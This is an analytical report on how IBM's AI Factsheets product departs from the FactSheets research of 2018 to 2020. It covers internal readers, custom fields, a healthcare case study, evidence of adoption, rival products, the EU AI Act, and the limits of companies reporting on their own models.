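The 2018 proposal was for suppliers to inform their customers, but IBM built software that companies use to keep records on themselves. It captures facts much as the research group wanted but differs from the group's plans in most other ways.

| | FactSheets research, 2018 to 2020 | AI Factsheets |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | At first a supplier's customers, later staff as well | Validators and approvers inside the company |
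| Subject | A whole AI service | One model or prompt template, grouped under a use case |
| Tools | An open interface for any maker's tools | Part of watsonx.governance, with a library for external models |
| Fields | A template designed with each kind of reader | Preset fields, plus any the customer adds |
| Test results | New results join the old ones | A new evaluation overwrites the last |

### Why the readers moved inside the company

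Arnold and colleagues expected the market to make suppliers publish FactSheets. They cited George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so won't pay extra for a good one. A FactSheet would let the supplier of a good AI service prove its quality. But the market puts pressure on suppliers only if customers turn down services that lack a FactSheet. A year later, Hind and colleagues still knew of no developers who regularly wrote such documents.

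A model validator at a bank has more leverage than a customer because the validator can refuse to approve a model until the facts are supplied. The bank also has a reason to pay for the record, because a regulator may ask how it tested the model. Richards and colleagues linked the validator's job to model risk management in 2020, citing a 2011 bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises American banks. IBM therefore had buyers who already needed this kind of record, and Sabhlok could promise them that automation would save their data scientists' time.

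The drawback is that outsiders may see none of this documentation. A bank can export its reports as PDFs, web pages or Word documents, according to IBM's *Generating reports for factsheets and model use cases (AI Factsheets)*. It could publish them, but if it has been frank with its own validator about a model's weaknesses, it has an obvious reason not to. Arnold and colleagues also thought a FactSheet could form the basis of a service level agreement, a contract that sets the performance a supplier must deliver. The customer has nothing to enforce if the record stays inside the supplier.

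### Single models in one vendor's software

Software can easily log a training run or a deployment because each involves one model in a known place. A service is harder to document because several companies may have made its parts. Arnold and colleagues hoped that the company selling the finished service would press each of these companies to supply a FactSheet for its own part, much as retailers press their suppliers to meet shoppers' expectations.

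IBM's nearest equivalent is the AI use case, and customers can produce a single report on everything in it. The evaluation results are still tied to individual models and prompts. An insurer might use one model to read handwritten claims and another to pick out suspicious ones. Both could pass their tests, yet the first could misread some amounts and lead the second to send honest customers to the fraud team. Somebody would have to think of testing the two models together and then add the result to the record.

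IBM followed the research more closely in its support for external models. In 2021 Datanami reported that the software would work with any model that other programs could reach through a REST API, a common way to exchange requests over the web. IBM's library for collecting facts covers external models, and customers can produce reports on them. But the library sends facts to IBM's own repository, which makes it less open than the 2019 design. In return for adopting all of watsonx.governance, customers get approvals and monitoring results in one place without building the connections themselves.

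### How far customers can change the fields

Customers can add fields, which IBM calls custom facts. According to IBM's *Adding custom facts to a factsheet*, an administrator defines the new fact in the Governance console, and someone then opens the use case and clicks a button to transfer it. The administrator can also number custom facts to set their order.

That numbering followed a complaint in April 2024, when someone acting for a client asked for a way to rearrange facts because a field called "Additional Information" would not stay at the bottom. The request, posted on IBM's public site for product ideas as *Arrangement of Default and Custom Facts* (IBM, 2024), listed the client's deadline as "Yesterday". IBM promised a fix for custom facts by the end of the year but had no date for letting customers rearrange the default ones.

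Reports are more flexible. According to IBM's *Managing and customizing report templates*, a customer with the right permissions can download a report template, edit the code and upload the new version. A company could therefore follow the research group's method inside the product by interviewing its validators and risk officers and writing a different report for each. This takes some programming, and the default template is ready to use without any interviews.

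### The healthcare case study

The best evidence on whether FactSheets help people comes from a team that made them by hand. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) studied a healthcare AI organisation that spent three months applying the seven-step method to four models. One, already in its 21st version, predicts a patient's risk of dying during a hospital stay. Another helps investigators find the relevant parts of insurance policies when they look into fraud and waste in Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The third predicts complications from surgery, and the fourth identifies groups whose health is likely to improve if their social circumstances do.

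The researchers held 17 interviews with 16 people. Seven interviews were with members of the teams writing the FactSheets, and ten were with readers, including a product manager, a database administrator and a regulatory specialist. The readers judged only the FactSheets for the Medicaid and mortality models because the teams had not finished any others.

None of the team members had training in designing for users, but they managed to follow the method. A data scientist on the Medicaid model tried to save time by skipping the interviews with readers and filling in a FactSheet based on a published example. Much of it was wrong for the readers, and the team had to rewrite it. Afterwards the other teams talked to readers first. Companies that buy AI Factsheets and start with the default fields risk the same problem.

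In all seven team interviews, people agreed that the method made documentation more consistent. Five said it had revealed new things to document, but only three said it had improved their documentation practices.

Nine of the ten readers preferred the FactSheets to their earlier documents. The tenth already knew the existing documents on the mortality model and saw no benefit in a new one. Readers liked having one place to look, with links to the details. A consultant copied an approved paragraph into a client's document, and the regulatory specialist expected to avoid three meetings with five or six people each.

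Seven readers still found something missing, and they mostly wanted different things. The business analyst could read the accuracy scores but didn't know what counted as a good one. The regulatory specialist wanted to see the known risks and what the team had done about them. A data scientist wanted a history of the model's evaluations, which a factsheet in IBM's product does not keep.

Each team member spent between 6 and 24 hours on a FactSheet. The two people on the Medicaid model reported a total of 39 hours, and the three on the mortality model reported 33. In a later summary, Piorkowski and colleagues gave 6 to 24 hours as the time needed for a whole FactSheet, which is too low for models that several people worked on. Later teams reused the Medicaid template, and Piorkowski and colleagues thought this would take very little extra work. One person still spent 24 hours on the surgery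 model, though another needed only 6 to 8 for the model about social circumstances.

The team members named the lack of tools for gathering facts as one of the main gaps. They had to search through scattered documents or find the colleague who knew the answer. IBM released AI Factsheets in January 2022, the same month as the paper, and its automatic capture of facts should help with part of this problem. It would not have helped team members find time to meet the readers, the difficulty they mentioned most often.

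It also would not have supplied many of the facts the readers asked for. The Medicaid template has fields for the conditions in which the model performs poorly, how much error its users can tolerate and when they should stop using it. IBM's standard fields for a machine learning model include none of these three judgments, though a customer can add them as custom facts. A reader could mistake a long page of measurements for a complete record even when these judgments are missing.

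The case study calls for caution, partly because Piorkowski, Richards and Hind all helped to write the method they were evaluating. They asked people for opinions and had no comparison group, so they couldn't show that having a FactSheet helped anyone make a better decision or catch a faulty model. Because they tested the method, their results also provide very little evidence about the product.

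### Who uses the product

AI Factsheets has been available since January 2022, but there is little evidence that companies buy it and even less that it works well for them. Regions Bank, the customer IBM named in 2020, was using Watson OpenScale, and IBM's own early trials tested the researchers' method, not the product. The client who complained about the order of the facts is better evidence, since the complaint suggests that the client was using the software.

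Downloads of the Python library are modest. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, counted 1,848 in a month as of May 2024. DepScope counted 457 in a week in March 2026, or roughly 2,000 a month, so the counts show no sign of much growth in nearly two years. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may download the same package every night, while a company that registers its models by clicking buttons may never need the library.

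In June 2026 Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on buying technology, published its first ranking of AI governance platforms and placed IBM among the Leaders, its top group. *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026) is IBM's own account of the ranking. Ashoori runs product and engineering for watsonx.governance, and Byrd works in marketing.

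The ranking is decent evidence that IBM is a serious competitor in this market, but it covers the whole of watsonx.governance, and Ashoori and Byrd never mention factsheets. They emphasise risk controls and write that governance can no longer rely on "documentation alone". Gartner also describes its rankings as opinions and does not advise buyers to choose only the highest-rated companies.

There seems to be no published independent evaluation of AI Factsheets. The OECD lists the product as *IBM Factsheets for AI Governance* in its public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, but does not vet or endorse the tools. It invites users to describe their experience with them, but the only entry for AI Factsheets, from June 2023, is about examples that IBM developed.

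### Rivals and public documentation

Amazon has also turned this kind of research into a product. Its SageMaker Model Cards, introduced in late 2022, are like IBM's product in that they are mainly records a company keeps about its own models, with fields for intended use, risk and evaluation results. Since two large competitors sell such similar products, it is reasonable to conclude that businesses want internal records of their models.

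Amazon also publishes AI Service Cards, which describe the intended uses and limits of some of its services, such as face matching. These are closer to the 2018 proposal than anything in watsonx.governance, because a supplier writes them for customers of its service. Amazon still decides what to test and report, which Arnold and colleagues wanted common standards to prevent.

IBM discloses a lot to the public about its own models. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. IBM scored 95, while the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how people use the models after release. IBM's score shows that a large company can publish far more than most do, but it doesn't show that AI Factsheets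 contributed. Given that score, the product's focus on internal use seems to reflect a judgment about what customers will pay for more than a dislike of openness at IBM.

### How much of the demand comes from law

The EU AI Act is an obvious reason to buy documentation software, but its main documentation duties are not yet in force. These duties cover high-risk systems, including most of those that assess people's creditworthiness, and EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but these fall on companies that make such models, including IBM, more than on a bank that uses one.

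So the Act cannot have created the original demand, although companies may well be preparing for it. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a survey, conducted for IBM, of more than 3,200 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East. Of those in the EU, 41% said they were speeding up investment in governance before the December 2027 deadline. IBM sells governance software, however, and "governance" could just as easily mean lawyers or training. In the UK, which the Act does not bind, the most common driver was the expectations of sector regulators, at 27%, which fits the older demand from banks.

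The Act mostly favours the kind of record IBM chose to sell. The amended text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires technical documentation that lets national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that EU countries approve to check products) assess whether a system complies. Companies do not have to publish this documentation. Smaller companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to create, so they may need software like IBM's less.

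Some of the 2018 idea also appears in the Act. A company that supplies a model or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information it will hand over. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The Act will also require providers of high-risk AI to sign an EU declaration of conformity, which is similar to the voluntary document that inspired FactSheets.

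### The objection that companies report on themselves

A company produces the factsheets for its own models and has reasons to make those models look good. Automatic capture partly addresses this problem, because a data scientist who wants to inflate an accuracy score has to interfere with the training code or the test data, which is harder than typing a better number into a form. But the data scientist can still choose easy test data, and the inventory contains only the models that someone has decided to track.

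Because new evaluation results overwrite old ones, a team could evaluate a model five times and stop when it passes, and the factsheet would show only the pass. Arnold and colleagues wanted results to be permanent, and imagined posting FactSheets to a blockchain. IBM's *Tracking assets in an AI use case* explains that the software keeps version numbers, but these identify the model and do not restore the results of failed tests. Anyone can also edit a factsheet in Word format before sending it to an outside reader.

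An independent validator is a better safeguard, provided the company appoints one and listens to them. Arnold and colleagues suggested that outside customers would not need a third party if standards defined each metric precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests themselves. This would work for a speech recognition service that anyone can call. It is much harder for a bank's credit model, because outsiders have neither the model nor the applicants' data.

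Arnold and colleagues expected that outside certification might eventually follow for the highest-stakes uses. But in IBM's 2026 survey, only 13% of executives said their organisations require independent assurance or certification for AI supplied by other companies.
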